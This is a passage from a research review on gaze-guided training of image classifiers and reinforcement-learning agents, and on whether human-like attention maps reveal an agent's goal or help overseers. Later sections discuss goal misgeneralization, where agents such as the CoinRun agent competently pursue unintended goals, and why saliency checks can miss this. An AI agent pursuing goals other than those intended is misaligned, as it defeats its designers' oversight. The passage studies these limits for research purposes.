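| RRR | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.93 | 0.75 |

On the heart images, ActDiff and GradMask improved both the map and the AUC. Masked training had the highest AUC, but its map highlighted the shoulder even more than the ordinary network's. These gains were small compared with the variation between training runs.

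The pneumonia results are clearer. ActDiff raised AUC from 0.20 to 0.68, although its maps overlapped less with the boxes than an ordinary network's maps did by all three saliency methods. GradMask's maps were the best or joint best by all three, but its AUC was 0.49, no better than guessing. That is still an improvement on 0.20, because the network no longer followed the reversed cue.

All the overlaps with the pneumonia boxes were very low, so this test cannot show what would happen if a method moved a network's attention fully into the boxes. Viviano and colleagues also caution that they used small datasets and extreme shifts. Still, their results show that a network can stop relying on a shortcut without its map improving, so a bad map is weak evidence that a network will generalize badly.

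### Causes that are not places

Viviano and colleagues conclude that the cause of poor generalization may not be confined to one region of the image. The direction of the X-ray beam changes how the lungs, shoulders and torso look, so a network can detect it from pixels inside the box marking the pneumonia. Its attention map would then look right even though it was relying on beam direction. A scanner's contrast settings are another such cause, because they affect every pixel.

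Conversely, a network may learn a useful pattern inside the region and respond to something similar outside it. This could explain why masked training left saliency on the background even though the network had never trained on an intact background.

The three methods that helped most with the pneumonia shortcut, masked training, ActDiff and adversarial training, lowered AUC by 0.11 to 0.26 when there was no shortcut to remove. Before using such a method, a developer would need some reason to expect that a cue in the training data will fail once the model is in use.

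### More human-like maps, the same accuracy

Knights (2026), in *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost*, trained a vision transformer to match human attention on everyday photographs. The human maps came from SALICON, a dataset that approximates fixations from people's use of a mouse instead of tracking their eyes. Knights minimised

L = L_distill + λ · L_KL

where L_KL is the divergence between the network's attention map and the human map. L_distill penalizes any change in the network's final summary of the image compared with the original network, and λ was 1. Training could change only the attention layers, about a third of the network's parameters.

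A control network had the same training, except that each photograph was paired with the human attention map of a different photograph. The tuned network matched human attention better than both the control and the original network on all five measures. It also came to favour small objects over large ones, as people do, although the training did not directly target this preference. The original network slightly favoured large objects, and the control had no preference. The changes were modest, however. People's attention is much more concentrated than the original network's, and tuning closed only about a tenth of that gap.

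Accuracy stayed the same on ordinary photographs, on photographs corrupted by effects such as noise and fog, and on ObjectNet, which varies the viewpoint and background of objects. Knights calculated Bayes factors and found that the results were between 89 and 243 times more likely if the original and tuned networks were equally accurate than if they were not.

The training procedure made this outcome likely. L_distill kept the final summary close to the original, and the layer that turns the summary into a label was frozen, so the network had little room to change its answers. The experiment therefore shows that a network's attention can become more human-like without the network getting better or worse at its task, even under distribution shift. Knights argues that the new maps are easier to interpret because psychologists can describe them in the terms they use for human gaze. But Knights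 did not test whether the tuned network relied on different parts of the photographs, so the result shows only that the explanation looks better.

A similar procedure cut the accuracy of a ResNet-50, a convolutional network, from 80.3% to 68.7%. It also made the network's attention less human-like, lowering its correlation with the human maps from 0.39 to 0.11, so the result doesn't show that human-like attention is harmful. Knights suggests that the procedure needs the separate attention layers of a transformer. Fel and colleagues had made a convolutional network much more human-like with hardly any change in accuracy, so the failure may come from this procedure rather than from convolutional networks in general.

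### Object masks in CAMAL

Hundal, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *CAMAL*, trained networks on object masks, which outline what the network is supposed to recognise. If α is the average saliency inside the mask and β the average outside it, training minimises

L = L_class + λ(β − α)

The researchers trained six types of network to classify breast ultrasound images, pet breeds and flower species. They compared CAMAL with ordinary training and with rougher maps from CLIP, a model trained to match images with text.

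The object masks greatly changed where the networks attended. Across the 18 combinations of network and dataset, the overlap between the saliency map and the object was 34% to 81% with CAMAL and 2% to 13% with CLIP's maps. The CAMAL maps were also more faithful by a standard test. When the researchers blacked out pixels in order of saliency, the network's confidence fell much faster than with CLIP guidance, and when they restored pixels to a black image in the same order, it recovered faster.

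The effect on accuracy was smaller. CAMAL had a higher average accuracy than ordinary training in 16 of the 18 combinations, but not all the differences were statistically significant. The gains averaged about 3 percentage points and varied widely. ConvNeXt gained 12 points on the ultrasound images, while MaxViT, the most accurate network without guidance, changed by less than a point on every dataset. CAMAL was more accurate than CLIP guidance in only half of the combinations. On the pet photographs, for example, the overlap between a vision transformer's attention and the animal was 80% with CAMAL and 3% with CLIP guidance, but its accuracy was nearly the same (85.5% with CAMAL and 85.9% with CLIP guidance).

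If the maps showed what the networks used, two networks with such different maps should differ more in accuracy. Perhaps both relied mainly on the animal, and CAMAL mostly corrected the map. The faithfulness results fit this explanation, because blacking out the animal should harm either network, but only CAMAL's map ranks those pixels first. All the test images came from the same datasets as the training images, so the study doesn't show how CAMAL would perform if a shortcut stopped working.

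Hundal and colleagues also tested CAMAL on agents in four scenarios of ViZDoom, a research platform based on the shooting game Doom. It moved the agents' saliency onto the relevant objects. These agents collected more reward on average than agents trained the ordinary way, but the difference was not statistically reliable over five training runs per scenario. The saliency maps came from the part of the agent that estimates future reward, so a better map doesn't show that the agent chose its actions for better reasons.

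### Radiologists' gaze

The case for using gaze is strongest in medicine. A collapsed lung may take up only 1.36% of a chest X-ray, and radiologists know where to look for it. They can also provide gaze data while doing their normal work. Karargyris, Kashyap and colleagues (2021), in *Creation and validation of a chest X-ray dataset with eye-tracking*, recorded where a radiologist looked while reading and reporting on 1,083 chest X-rays, and other researchers have since trained networks on these recordings.

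Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Eye-gaze-guided Vision Transformer for Rectifying Shortcut Learning*, divided each image into 196 patches and hid all but the 49 that radiologists had looked at most. This raised accuracy on mammograms to 92.8%, from 83.1% for an ordinary transformer of the same size. The test set contained only about 83 images, so the gain is eight more correct answers. On X-rays of collapsed lungs, accuracy rose from 81.2% to 85.6%, but AUC did not improve.

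In *Gaze-directed Vision GNN for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Medical Image*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used predicted gaze to decide which parts of the image the network should combine. Accuracy rose from 83.2% to 87.2% on the collapsed-lung dataset and from 75.7% to 85.1% on the X-rays from Karargyris and colleagues.

The collapsed-lung results are hard to interpret. Only 268 of the 1,170 X-rays show a collapsed lung, so a program that always answered "no" would be right about 77% of the time. Three ordinary ResNets scored between 69% and 72% in the study by Ma and colleagues, but between 83% and 84% in the study by Wu and colleagues. This gap between the two studies' baselines is much larger than the 4-point gain from gaze in either study.

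Both papers' titles refer to correcting shortcuts, but their evidence for this comes from saliency maps. Ma and colleagues inspected Grad-CAM maps of 410 mammograms and judged that gaze had improved 264 of them. Wu and colleagues showed examples in which their network attended to the diseased area and other networks did not. Neither study tested the networks on images where a known shortcut no longer worked.

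Li, Xue and Su (2025), in *Gaze-Guided Learning*, make a similar claim about everyday photographs. Adding gaze raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 71.0% to 81.8%, but their network receives a person's recorded gaze with each test image. The way someone looks at a horse may itself help the network identify it, so the gain doesn't show that the network's own attention improved.

Training on gaze can also improve where a network attends without improving its diagnoses. In *Localization supervision of chest x-ray classifiers using label-specific eye-tracking annotation*, Bigolin Lanfredi, Schroeder and Tasdizen (2023) matched radiologists' eye movements to the words they were dictating, to link each abnormality to a place in the X-ray. Training on these places helped networks locate abnormalities but did not affect how well they classified the images.

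### Gaze at other hospitals

*GazeRIB* (Kittisut, Gabriel and colleagues, October 2026) tested gaze-trained networks on X-rays from elsewhere. The study used gaze recordings from five radiologists and three residents, who had each read the same 80 chest X-rays up to nine times. The researchers darkened the parts that a reader had not looked at and trained seven types of network on the darkened images. They then froze each network and trained a new output layer on the original images.

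The main task was to grade the severity of lung disease in 2,897 X-rays from Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. The researchers also tested the networks, without retraining, on the simpler task of telling normal X-rays from abnormal ones in two outside datasets. The table shows the change in percentage points compared with networks trained without gaze. The F1 score penalizes both missed cases and false alarms.

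| Gaze used in training | Emory, F1 | SIIM-FISABIO-RSNA, AUC | MIMIC-Eye, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reader (average of eight) | +1.87 | +0.03 | −1.40 |
| Three residents | +5.85 | +1.93 | −0.45 |
| Five radiologists | +5.39 | +1.96 | −0.95 |
| Four radiologists, one resident | +5.33 | +2.39 | −0.58 |
| All eight readers | +7.47 | +4.24 | +0.75 |

Gaze from every group of readers improved the networks' performance at Emory and on the first outside dataset. On the second, no group's gaze made a significant difference, and gaze from a single reader made the networks slightly worse. The radiologist whose gaze helped most at Emory ranked last of the eight on both outside datasets. The benefit also depended on the network. With gaze from all eight readers, four of the five convolutional networks gained 10 to 15 points at Emory, while the vision transformer got worse on every measure.

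The gains may not come from gaze. Kittisut and colleagues acknowledge that they trained only the output layer of the comparison networks, whereas they first adapted all the layers of the gaze-trained networks to chest X-rays. They did not include a control network with the same two stages of training on the 80 X-rays without any darkening.

That control matters even more because hiding less of the image seemed to help. In readings without AI assistance, one reader's gaze left about 21% of an X-ray visible, while the combined gaze of all eight left 45% visible. The researchers say that masking removes diagnostic information and that several readers are needed to limit the loss. Radiologists look at somewhat different things. *Seeing through experts' eyes* reports average correlations between their gaze paths of 0.55 horizontally and 0.58 vertically. Pooling their gaze may therefore help mainly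 by restoring what any one of them leaves out. If so, showing the whole image might work even better.

### Errors with attention in the right place

Correcting attention can't help much if a network makes its errors while attending to the right area. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) examined this without using gaze in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* They trained two networks on X-rays from the NIH Clinical Center in the United States, then tested them on X-rays from the same center, Stanford Hospital and two hospitals in Hanoi. For each finding, they divided the share of saliency inside the chest by the share of the image that the chest occupied. A score of 1 means saliency was no more concentrated in the chest than elsewhere.

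For the convolutional network, the median score was between 1.55 and 1.67 at every site, for both false alarms and correct findings. Fewer than 3% of the network's positive findings scored below 1. Moving its attention to the chest would therefore have corrected few of its false alarms.

The relation between attention and accuracy also differed between sites. Among findings with similar confidence, those with saliency more concentrated on the chest were slightly more likely to be wrong at the NIH but more likely to be right in Hanoi. Adding the chest score to an error detector tuned at the NIH therefore made the detector worse in Hanoi. For both networks and at every site, AUC improved by at most 0.011 over using the network's confidence alone.

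Part of the explanation is mathematical. In networks like this one, the last step averages a grid of features over the image and adds them up with a weight for each. If Aₖ(i) is feature k at position i, wₖ is its weight for a given disease, b is a constant and n is the number of positions, the score for that disease is

y = b + (1/n) · Σᵢ Σₖ wₖAₖ(i)

The inner sum, calculated at each position, is the class activation map, on which Grad-CAM is based. Because the map is the disease score spread out over the image, it is not independent evidence that the score is right.

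The chest is a large area, so a finer correction might still help. In 57.5% of cases, the peak of the convolutional network's map fell inside the outlines that radiologists had drawn around abnormalities, compared with 88.8% for points that other radiologists chose.

### When correcting attention helps

Correcting attention makes the most sense when a model relies on a shortcut that sits in a separate part of the image and will stop working once the model is deployed. The box in the corner of Viviano and colleagues' toy pictures is one such shortcut. Ma and colleagues describe another, in which a network learned to detect pneumonia from a hospital's metal token at the corner of the X-ray and did much worse at other hospitals. A radiologist has no reason to look at the token, so gaze could in principle separate it from signs of the disease.

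Gaze cannot distinguish a shortcut from the evidence if experts look at both. *RoentMod* (2025), a study that uses altered X-rays, suggests that networks trained to detect several diseases may use one as a sign of another because they often occur together. A radiologist would examine both abnormalities, so a gaze map would mark both as relevant. The copycat problem in agents is hard to fix with gaze for the same reason.

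The parts that the map leaves out must also be unnecessary for the task. *The Importance of Background Information for Out of Distribution Generalization* (2022) reports that, on medical images, making networks focus only on abnormal regions reduced their reliance on spurious cues but worked no better than ordinary training. Ma and colleagues allowed for this by returning the hidden patches to their network just before its last layer. The choice of visible patches still mattered. When they kept a single block of 49 patches around the most-viewed point instead of the 49 most-viewed patches, accuracy on mammograms fell to 79.5%, lower than without gaze.

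Guidance is also more useful when training data are scarce. In *Follow My Eye* (2022), gaze made networks less likely to memorise a small set of training images. *Leveraging Human Selective Attention for Medical Image Analysis with Limited Training Data* (2021) also found a benefit with little data, but credits much of it to the design of its method, since two other gaze-based methods did worse. Even with small datasets, guidance doesn't always help. When Ma and colleagues tried the method from *Follow My Eye* with three networks on two datasets, accuracy rose in three of the six comparisons and fell in three.

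Finally, the training has to change what the network's decision depends on. Researchers can't confirm this from a better map, but they can test it by changing the suspected cue while leaving the real evidence unchanged, as Viviano and colleagues did when they swapped the corners.

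## Does similar attention mean a similar goal?

An agent can respond to the right part of an image and still pursue the wrong goal. Psychologists have tested many times whether they can infer a person's goal from where that person looks. Inferring an agent's goal from how closely its attention matches human gaze is a separate problem. Good results with people don't carry over to agents, because a network can produce a human-like attention map for reasons unrelated to what the person wanted.

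### Reading a person's task from their gaze

Research on people goes back to the psychologist Alfred Yarbus, whose book on eye movements appeared in English in 1967. Yarbus showed an observer Ilya Repin's painting *Unexpected Visitor*, in which a man walks in on a family at home. He changed the instructions between viewings, asking the observer to estimate the people's ages in one and remember their clothes in another. The eye movements changed markedly with the instruction. But Yarbus reported results for only one person, who looked at the painting for 21 minutes with his head held almost still and a device attached to his eyes.

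Even if a task changes where someone looks, an onlooker may not be able to infer the task from their gaze, because the picture and the viewer's habits affect gaze too. Greene, Liu and Wolfe tested this in 2012. People looked at photographs to memorise them, or to judge which decade they came from, how well the people in them knew each other, or how wealthy those people were. A program could identify the photograph and the viewer from the eye movements better than chance, but it could not identify the task, and neither could human judges.

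In *Defending Yarbus*, Borji and Itti (2014) reanalysed the same recordings with a different algorithm and identified the task 34.1% of the time, against 25% for guessing. They also recorded 21 people looking at 15 scenes under Yarbus's seven instructions, and identified the instruction 24.2% of the time, against 14.3% for guessing. *Predicting an observer's task using multi-fixation pattern analysis* also predicted the task from the 2012 recordings, using more powerful algorithms. Gaze therefore does contain information about the task, although a program that is right a third of the time would misjudge most viewers.

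Accuracy may depend on how different the tasks are. Borji, Lennartz and Pomplun (2015) mention another experiment in which a program chose among four viewing tasks and was right more than 80% of the time. The tasks in the 2012 study were more alike, since in three of them viewers had to judge the people or the period in the same photograph.

*Advancing eye movement analysis through compositional modeling* (Fačevicová, Vymazal and Popelka, 2026) describes the largest repeat of Yarbus's experiment, in which 144 people viewed the painting under seven instructions. The researchers measured how each person divided their viewing time among seven areas, such as the furniture, the children and the visitor. A program identified the instruction from these shares alone 51.7% of the time. People asked to estimate how long the visitor had been away spent more than half of their viewing time on him.

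People with different goals can look at the same places. The program often confused people who were memorising clothes with people who were estimating ages, since both groups looked at the figures and ignored the furniture.

Two features of the experiment probably made the task easier to identify. Everyone received the instructions in the same order, so the program may have partly detected how familiar the painting had become to the viewer. The experiment also used only one painting, so the program could learn to link time spent looking at one man with one question, which wouldn't help with a new picture.

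### Gazette

These programs all choose from a short list of tasks. *Gaze-to-text Generation* (Mondal, Samaras and colleagues, 2026) presents Gazette, a model that writes a description of the goal instead. Gazette takes an image and a list of one person's fixations, with the position and duration of each. It outputs the type of task and the specific goal, which may be an object to find, a phrase such as "red car on the right", or a question about the image.

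The difficulty is that gaze also reflects personal habits. Mondal and colleagues write a person's sequence of fixations as

S = f(I, D) + U

where I is the image, D is the goal and U is whatever is peculiar to that person. A single recording cannot separate f from U. But when several people look at the same image with the same goal, f stays the same while U varies, so whatever their eye movements have in common probably comes from the goal.

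The researchers therefore gave GPT-4 the fixations of several people at once, together with their shared goal and a list of the objects in the image, and had it summarise the common pattern. They trained Gazette to produce these summaries as well as the goals. After training, Gazette needs only one person's gaze.

Gazette did best when people were searching for an object that was in the picture. It identified the right object, out of 18 kinds, in 77.3% of cases. A simpler model that described only what the person looked at last was right in 61.8% of cases, so much of Gazette's success probably comes from recognising the last object people looked at.

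When the object was absent, Gazette was right in 44.3% of cases, compared with about 6% expected from guessing at random among 18 kinds of object. But the images also contain clues, because the researchers who built the dataset chose pictures that suited the missing object, such as a kitchen for a sink. A fair test of what gaze adds would compare Gazette with a model that guesses from the picture alone.

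Gazette could infer fairly well from people's gaze which object they were looking for, but it was much worse at inferring what question they were trying to answer. GPT-4 graded its output from 1 to 10. Gazette's object descriptions averaged 6.6 for whether they referred to the same object as the description people had been given. Its reconstructed questions averaged 2.8 for overlap with the real ones and 2.1 for whether they had the same answer.

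### Goals from a known list

Robots can use gaze to infer what their operator wants when there are only a few possibilities. Genua, Tabasso and colleagues (2026), in *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks*, built a system in which a person steers a robot arm with a game controller while an eye tracker records where they look on the screen. The robot knows the positions of six possible targets but not which one the person wants. It starts with equal belief in each and keeps updating:

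bₜ(g) ∝ P(Mₜ | g) · P(Zₜ | g) · bₜ₋₁(g)

Here bₜ(g) is the belief at time t that the target is g, Mₜ is the direction in which the person is steering and Zₜ is where they are looking. Belief in a target rises when the steering and the gaze both fit it. The actual system also smooths the updates so that one stray glance has less effect. As belief concentrates on one target, the robot takes over more of the movement.

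With 20 participants, this system cut the time needed to retrieve an object by at least 61% and the amount of steering by at least 60%, compared with two other ways of sharing control. Those methods didn't use gaze, but they also differed from this system in other ways, so it's unclear how much gaze contributed to the gains.

The robot needs to know only what the operator wants to pick up next. Inferring what someone values more generally is harder. *Eye guidance in natural vision* (Tatler, Hayhoe and colleagues, 2011) discusses an explanation of gaze in everyday tasks in which people look where they can gain reward and reduce uncertainty. On this view, people may rarely look at something they value if they already know all they need to about it. A cook who knows where the salt is may reach for it without looking, and someone who inferred the cook's preferences from gaze alone would then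 underestimate how much the cook values salt.

### Human-like maps that barely change with the task

If likeness to human gaze were a sign of a shared goal, the networks whose attention best matches human gaze should also shift their attention as people do when the goal changes. The captioning study by Christian and colleagues is a small test of this. They built four networks by pairing each of two image encoders, a convolutional network (CNN) and a vision transformer (ViT), with each of two decoders, which turn the encoded image into words. One decoder was an LSTM, an older design that writes each word from a running summary of the caption so far, and the other was a transformer. All four networks trained on the same captions.

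The table compares the networks' attention weights with people's gaze on the study's two tasks. Likeness is a percentage of the human ceiling. The last column gives the correlation between the attention maps for the two tasks, so a lower number means attention changed more between tasks.

| Network | Likeness, describing the scene | Likeness, saying what someone attends to | Correlation between tasks |
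|---|---|---|---|
| CNN + LSTM | 89% | 89% | 0.75 |
| ViT + LSTM | 83% | 81% | 0.77 |
| CNN + transformer | 60% | 74% | 0.34 |
| ViT + transformer | 47% | 57% | 0.35 |
| People | – | – | 0.66 |

The networks whose attention was closest to human gaze changed their attention least, so someone who chose a network for that similarity would have picked one whose attention depended relatively little on its task.

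The LSTM networks' nearly flat maps help explain this, because they followed the centre of the photograph more closely than the transformer networks' maps did. Viewers tend to look near the centre in both tasks, so such a map can score well on both while changing little. Once Christian and colleagues removed the centre's influence from the description task, the CNN network with an LSTM was no longer significantly closer to human gaze than the one with a transformer.

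A high score does not require much understanding of the other task either. When people had to say what someone in the photograph was attending to, a map that marked every person reached 98% of the ceiling, higher than any of the four networks. The map contained no information about which person mattered or what that person was looking at.

Four networks are too few to establish a general trade-off between human likeness and sensitivity to the task, and the two decoders differed in size as well as design. The people received a new instruction for the second task, whereas Christian and colleagues trained each network further on about 3,300 captions for that task, then compared the two versions. The change in the networks' attention therefore includes the effects of extra training.

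Zhang avoided this problem by giving the same vision-language models different instructions. For each photograph, Zhang subtracted the free-viewing map from the search map, which cancels anything that attracts attention under both instructions, and did the same for people. Qwen's difference maps had an average correlation with the human ones of 0.53 when the target was present and 0.31 when it was absent. The correlation was positive for over 99% and 92% of the photographs, respectively. This is a better measure than similarity on one task, because attention that doesn't depend on the goal can't raise the correlation.

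A single similarity score is much harder to interpret. When Qwen was told to view freely, its points still had an average correlation of 0.35 with the fixations of people who were searching. When it searched for an absent object, its correlation with human searchers was only slightly higher, at 0.45. An overseer who saw a score of 0.4 on one photograph could not tell which instruction the model had received.

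Zhang also wrote each goal into the prompt. The study therefore shows that models given a human goal tend to choose places similar to those people choose. It does not show that an overseer could infer an unknown goal from those places. The models also arrived at the places differently from people. Qwen often concluded that the target was absent before listing where it might have been, whereas people look at the likely places to find out whether the target is there.

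### The agent that ran past the coin

The main worry about agents' goals is that an agent may do well in training while learning to pursue something its designers did not intend. If it then competently pursues that unintended goal in new situations, this is called goal misgeneralization. In an ordinary failure to generalize, the agent instead gets stuck or acts senselessly. Langosco, Koch and colleagues gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022).

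Their best-known example is CoinRun, a game in which a character runs and jumps past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. In the training levels, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

In training, running right and fetching the coin had led to the same actions and the same reward, so the agent could have learned either goal. Langosco and colleagues suggest that agents tend to learn whichever goal is easier. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that spreading the coins over the last 20% of the level was enough for an agent to learn to collect them anywhere.

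Langosco and colleagues also give a formal definition. Let τ be the path an agent takes in the new environment. Goal misgeneralization occurs if the agent earns little reward and, on average,

p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ)

The left side is the probability of the path if the agent is pursuing a goal, averaged over many possible goals. The right side is the probability of the path if the agent is following a routine with no goal. In a small grid world, this test put the probability that an agent was pursuing a goal at more than 99.9% for one heading for the goal's old location, and at about 7% for one that got stuck when it started from a new place. The definition uses only the agent's path, not its attention.

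Attention could still offer a clue, but probably not in the original levels. A person playing them would look at the coin, and because the coin is next to the wall, a blurred gaze map would probably cover both. An agent that responded to either the coin or the wall could match that map. Training the agent to match human gaze would have the same problem.

In another of the researchers' games, the agent collects keys to open chests and earns a reward only for the chests. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. In mazes with more keys than chests, it went out of its way to collect keys it could not use. A human expert in the training mazes would also look for keys, because each one opens a chest. The expert's gaze and the agent's attention could therefore match closely there, even if the expert wanted keys only to open chests and the agent would collect them whether or not it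 could use them.

### Two goals inside one agent

The CoinRun agent has an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. Langosco and colleagues found that the critic's estimate was much higher at the end of the level, and that showing or removing the coin made no discernible difference to it. A saliency map they made from the critic's gradients highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin.

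The researchers made the wall permeable to test whether reaching it was also the actor's goal. The critic's estimate was highest just before the agent passed through. The agent kept moving right in all 114 cases, though it should have stopped there or turned back if the actor had been pursuing the critic's highest estimate. The actor's goal seems to have been to move right, not to reach the wall.

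Anyone who inferred the actor's goal from a saliency map of the critic would therefore have been wrong. The map also could not have shown that the coin made no difference to the critic. The researchers learned that by comparing images with and without the coin.

Researchers face a similar ambiguity in inverse reinforcement learning, where they infer a person's reward from recorded behaviour. Langosco and colleagues explain that the same behaviour may be the best choice under two different rewards that would lead to different choices elsewhere. Gaze would help tell the two rewards apart only if people pursuing them looked at different things.

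### How much one look is worth

An invented example shows how the value of a match depends on the situation. Suppose an overseer has a CoinRun agent that wants either the coin or the right-hand wall, and considers the two equally likely. The overseer checks whether the agent's saliency map highlights the coin. By Bayes' rule,

new odds = old odds × P(highlights coin | wants coin) / P(highlights coin | wants wall)

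In the training levels, the coin is beside the wall, so we can assume that each agent's map highlights the coin 90% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.9 = 1, so even odds stay even. The overseer would therefore learn nothing about the goal, even from a perfect match in a thousand frames.

Now suppose someone moves the coin to the middle of the level. The agent whose goal is the coin still highlights it 90% of the time. The agent whose goal is the wall highlights the coin only 30% of the time, perhaps because the coin is bright or in the way.

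| Situation | Wants coin: highlights it | Wants wall: highlights coin | Odds of wanting coin if highlighted | Odds if not highlighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin beside the wall | 90% | 90% | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| Coin moved | 90% | 30% | 3 to 1 | 1 to 7 |

If the agent looks at the moved coin once, the odds that its goal is the coin rise to 0.9/0.3, or 3 to 1, which is a probability of 75%. A look at the coin in a second, independent level would raise the odds to 9 to 1. Looks in neighbouring frames of the same level would add much less evidence, because an agent that looks at the coin in one frame will probably look at it in the next.

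Moving the coin made the two goals lead to different attention, so the overseer can use attention to tell them apart. But the overseer can now also watch where the agent goes, which is more direct evidence of its goal. Attention is most useful when the overseer needs to know the goal before the agent acts, or when letting it act would be dangerous.

The calculation also requires knowing how often agents with each goal highlight the coin. The percentages here are made up. To measure the real ones, researchers would need many agents whose goals they had already established in some other way.

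### Seeking and avoiding

An agent may attend to something because it wants to reach it or avoid it. Atrey and colleagues collected claims about saliency maps, including two about the same Ms. Pac-Man agent. In one, the agent attends to two ghosts in a corner and keeps to another part of the maze. In the other, it attends to three vulnerable ghosts and chases them. The researchers who made these claims did not test them, but both behaviours make sense under the game's rules, since ghosts are usually dangerous and sometimes worth points.

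In the coin example, an agent that wanted to avoid coins would also have to attend to them. If it too highlighted the moved coin 90% of the time, the likelihood ratio between seeking and avoiding would be 1, and further looks would not help tell them apart. Similarly, a human gaze map can show that a player fixated on a ghost, but not whether the player was fleeing or hunting it, so an agent can match the player's gaze while doing the opposite. Guo and colleagues watched agents run into ghosts even though the agents had attended to them much as a person would.

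### The right object for the wrong reason

Even when an agent attends to a single object, a heat map does not show which of the object's features the agent is using. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. During training, a heat map could have highlighted the yellow line without showing whether the agent was looking for something yellow or a line.

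Ramanauskas and Şimşek investigated this preference in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) by training more than 1,000 agents in a simpler maze. An agent receives each image as separate red, green and blue channels. Yellow appears in both red and green, so agents could learn to find the yellow line through either channel. The researchers tested 100 agents, which differed only in their random seed, on a green line and a yellow gem. Many went for the line and others for the gem, and most still moved through the maze competently.

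Among 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one was highly capable and also strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line.

These results are a problem for comparisons with human gaze, because such agents may have very similar attention maps. In the Atari study by Guo and colleagues, agents that differed only in their random seed had almost identical maps. Those agents played other games, and nobody has compared the maps of the maze agents. But the maze agents all had to find the same line in training, so there is little reason to expect their maps to show which channel they used.

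Attention can also differ when the reward is the same. Beylier and colleagues compared how agents trained with four algorithms on the same rewards divided their saliency among the objects in four Atari games. On a scale from 0 (no separation) to 1 (complete separation), the groups' separation ranged from 0.80 to 0.93. The researchers also found differences in attention between agents that played equally well.

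Changing the reward produced a similar separation. In the two-ball version of Pong, the separation was 0.97 between agents rewarded for hitting the second ball and agents that were not. So reward does affect attention, and these agents' choices between the balls followed their attention. But an overseer who finds that two agents attend to different things can't tell from this alone whether they have different goals or just learned by different methods.

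### Why neglect may be better evidence

Defenders of attention checks can argue that neglect is strong evidence against a shared goal, even if a match is only weak evidence for one. An agent that does not respond to the coin at all cannot reliably reach it when it moves. In the invented example, a highlighted coin multiplies the odds of the intended goal by three, while a coin that is not highlighted divides them by seven.

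Some of the experiments support this reply. The critic in CoinRun gave the same estimates with and without the coin, and the agent ignored coins in new places. When Beylier and colleagues changed parts of the Breakout screen that had received little saliency, the agents played as well as before, which suggests that low saliency did mean the agents weren't using those parts.

The argument works only if pursuing the goal requires attention to the neglected object. Beylier and colleagues also trained a simulated arm to press whichever of four coloured buttons a display indicated, and rewarded it for pressing the right one. When the buttons always stayed in the same places, the agents did not need to see where they were and relied heavily on the sensed position of the arm. Agents trained with buttons that shifted by up to 10 centimetres earned their reward in the same way but needed to see where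 the buttons were, and they attended to them significantly more.

The agents in the first group had learned to reach fixed positions and might fail if the buttons moved. An overseer watching them might wrongly conclude that they did not care about the buttons. An agent that neglects a relevant object may generalize poorly even if its goal is right. The same caution applies to the far-sighted Atari agents, which attended to a life counter people rarely look at because the discount factor had changed which rewards mattered.

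A map made by blurring can also make an agent seem to ignore an object that matters to its goal, because the map can miss a cue that another object duplicates. In the training levels of CoinRun, an agent whose goal was the coin could find it by running to the wall, so its map might barely highlight the coin. There is stronger evidence that an agent ignores the coin when the coin has been moved away from the wall and removing it doesn't change the agent's choices.

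### The missing test

No published study appears to have directly tested whether the similarity between an agent's attention and human gaze predicts the agent's goal. The studies that compare agents' attention with human gaze measure scores, success rates or predictions of human actions. The studies of goal misgeneralization change the environment and test what the agent pursues, without comparing its attention with a person's. Beylier and colleagues came closest by linking attention to choices between two balls, but they did not use human gaze.

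Researchers could build on the maze experiments to run such a test. They could train several hundred agents that differ only in their random seed, record people playing the same levels, and score each agent's attention similarity before changing anything. They could then separate the intended goal from its substitutes, for example by offering the right shape in the wrong colour, and count how often each agent pursued the intended goal. If attention similarity carries information about goals, agents with higher scores should choose the intended object more often, even among agents that did equally well in training.

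The test should also include simpler predictors that use no human data, such as the agent's saliency on the intended object. If that worked as well, comparing the agent's attention with human gaze would add nothing to knowing what the agent attends to.

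## Do human-like attention maps help people oversee agents?

An overseer who can't reliably test an agent's goal may still want to see what the agent is responding to. Some papers on gaze training claim their methods help with this, because an agent with a human-like attention map should be easier to understand and trust. But people can like a map that doesn't help them notice mistakes. To test whether a map helps, researchers have to show people some wrong decisions and count how many they catch with and without it.

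### The evidence in gaze-training papers

Banayeeanzade and colleagues call agents trained with GABRIL "highly interpretable". Their evidence is two images from a single left turn in the driving simulator, one with the agent waiting at a traffic light and the other with it giving way to a bicycle. The GABRIL agent's maps highlight the bicycle, the oncoming cars and the road it is turning into, while the plain clone's maps are harder to interpret. Two images from one turn don't show how often the maps look this sensible, and the researchers did not test whether people could use them.

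*Gaze-Regularized Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* claims that human-like attention enhances trust in robots. It supports this with pictures and the increased overlap between the policy's attention and predicted gaze, but not with a user study. One picture comes from a failed attempt to pick up a bowl, in which the policy attended to a cabinet handle instead. An overseer might take this as a warning sign, but to judge whether it is reliable, they would need to know how often the robot attends to the handle and still succeeds, which the researchers do not report.

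### Finding a shortcut

No published user study appears to have tested the attention maps of gaze-trained agents, so the best evidence comes from studies of image classifiers. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked 200 people to judge dog-breed classifiers, some normal and some trained to rely on a planted cue. About half of the participants had trained a machine learning model before.

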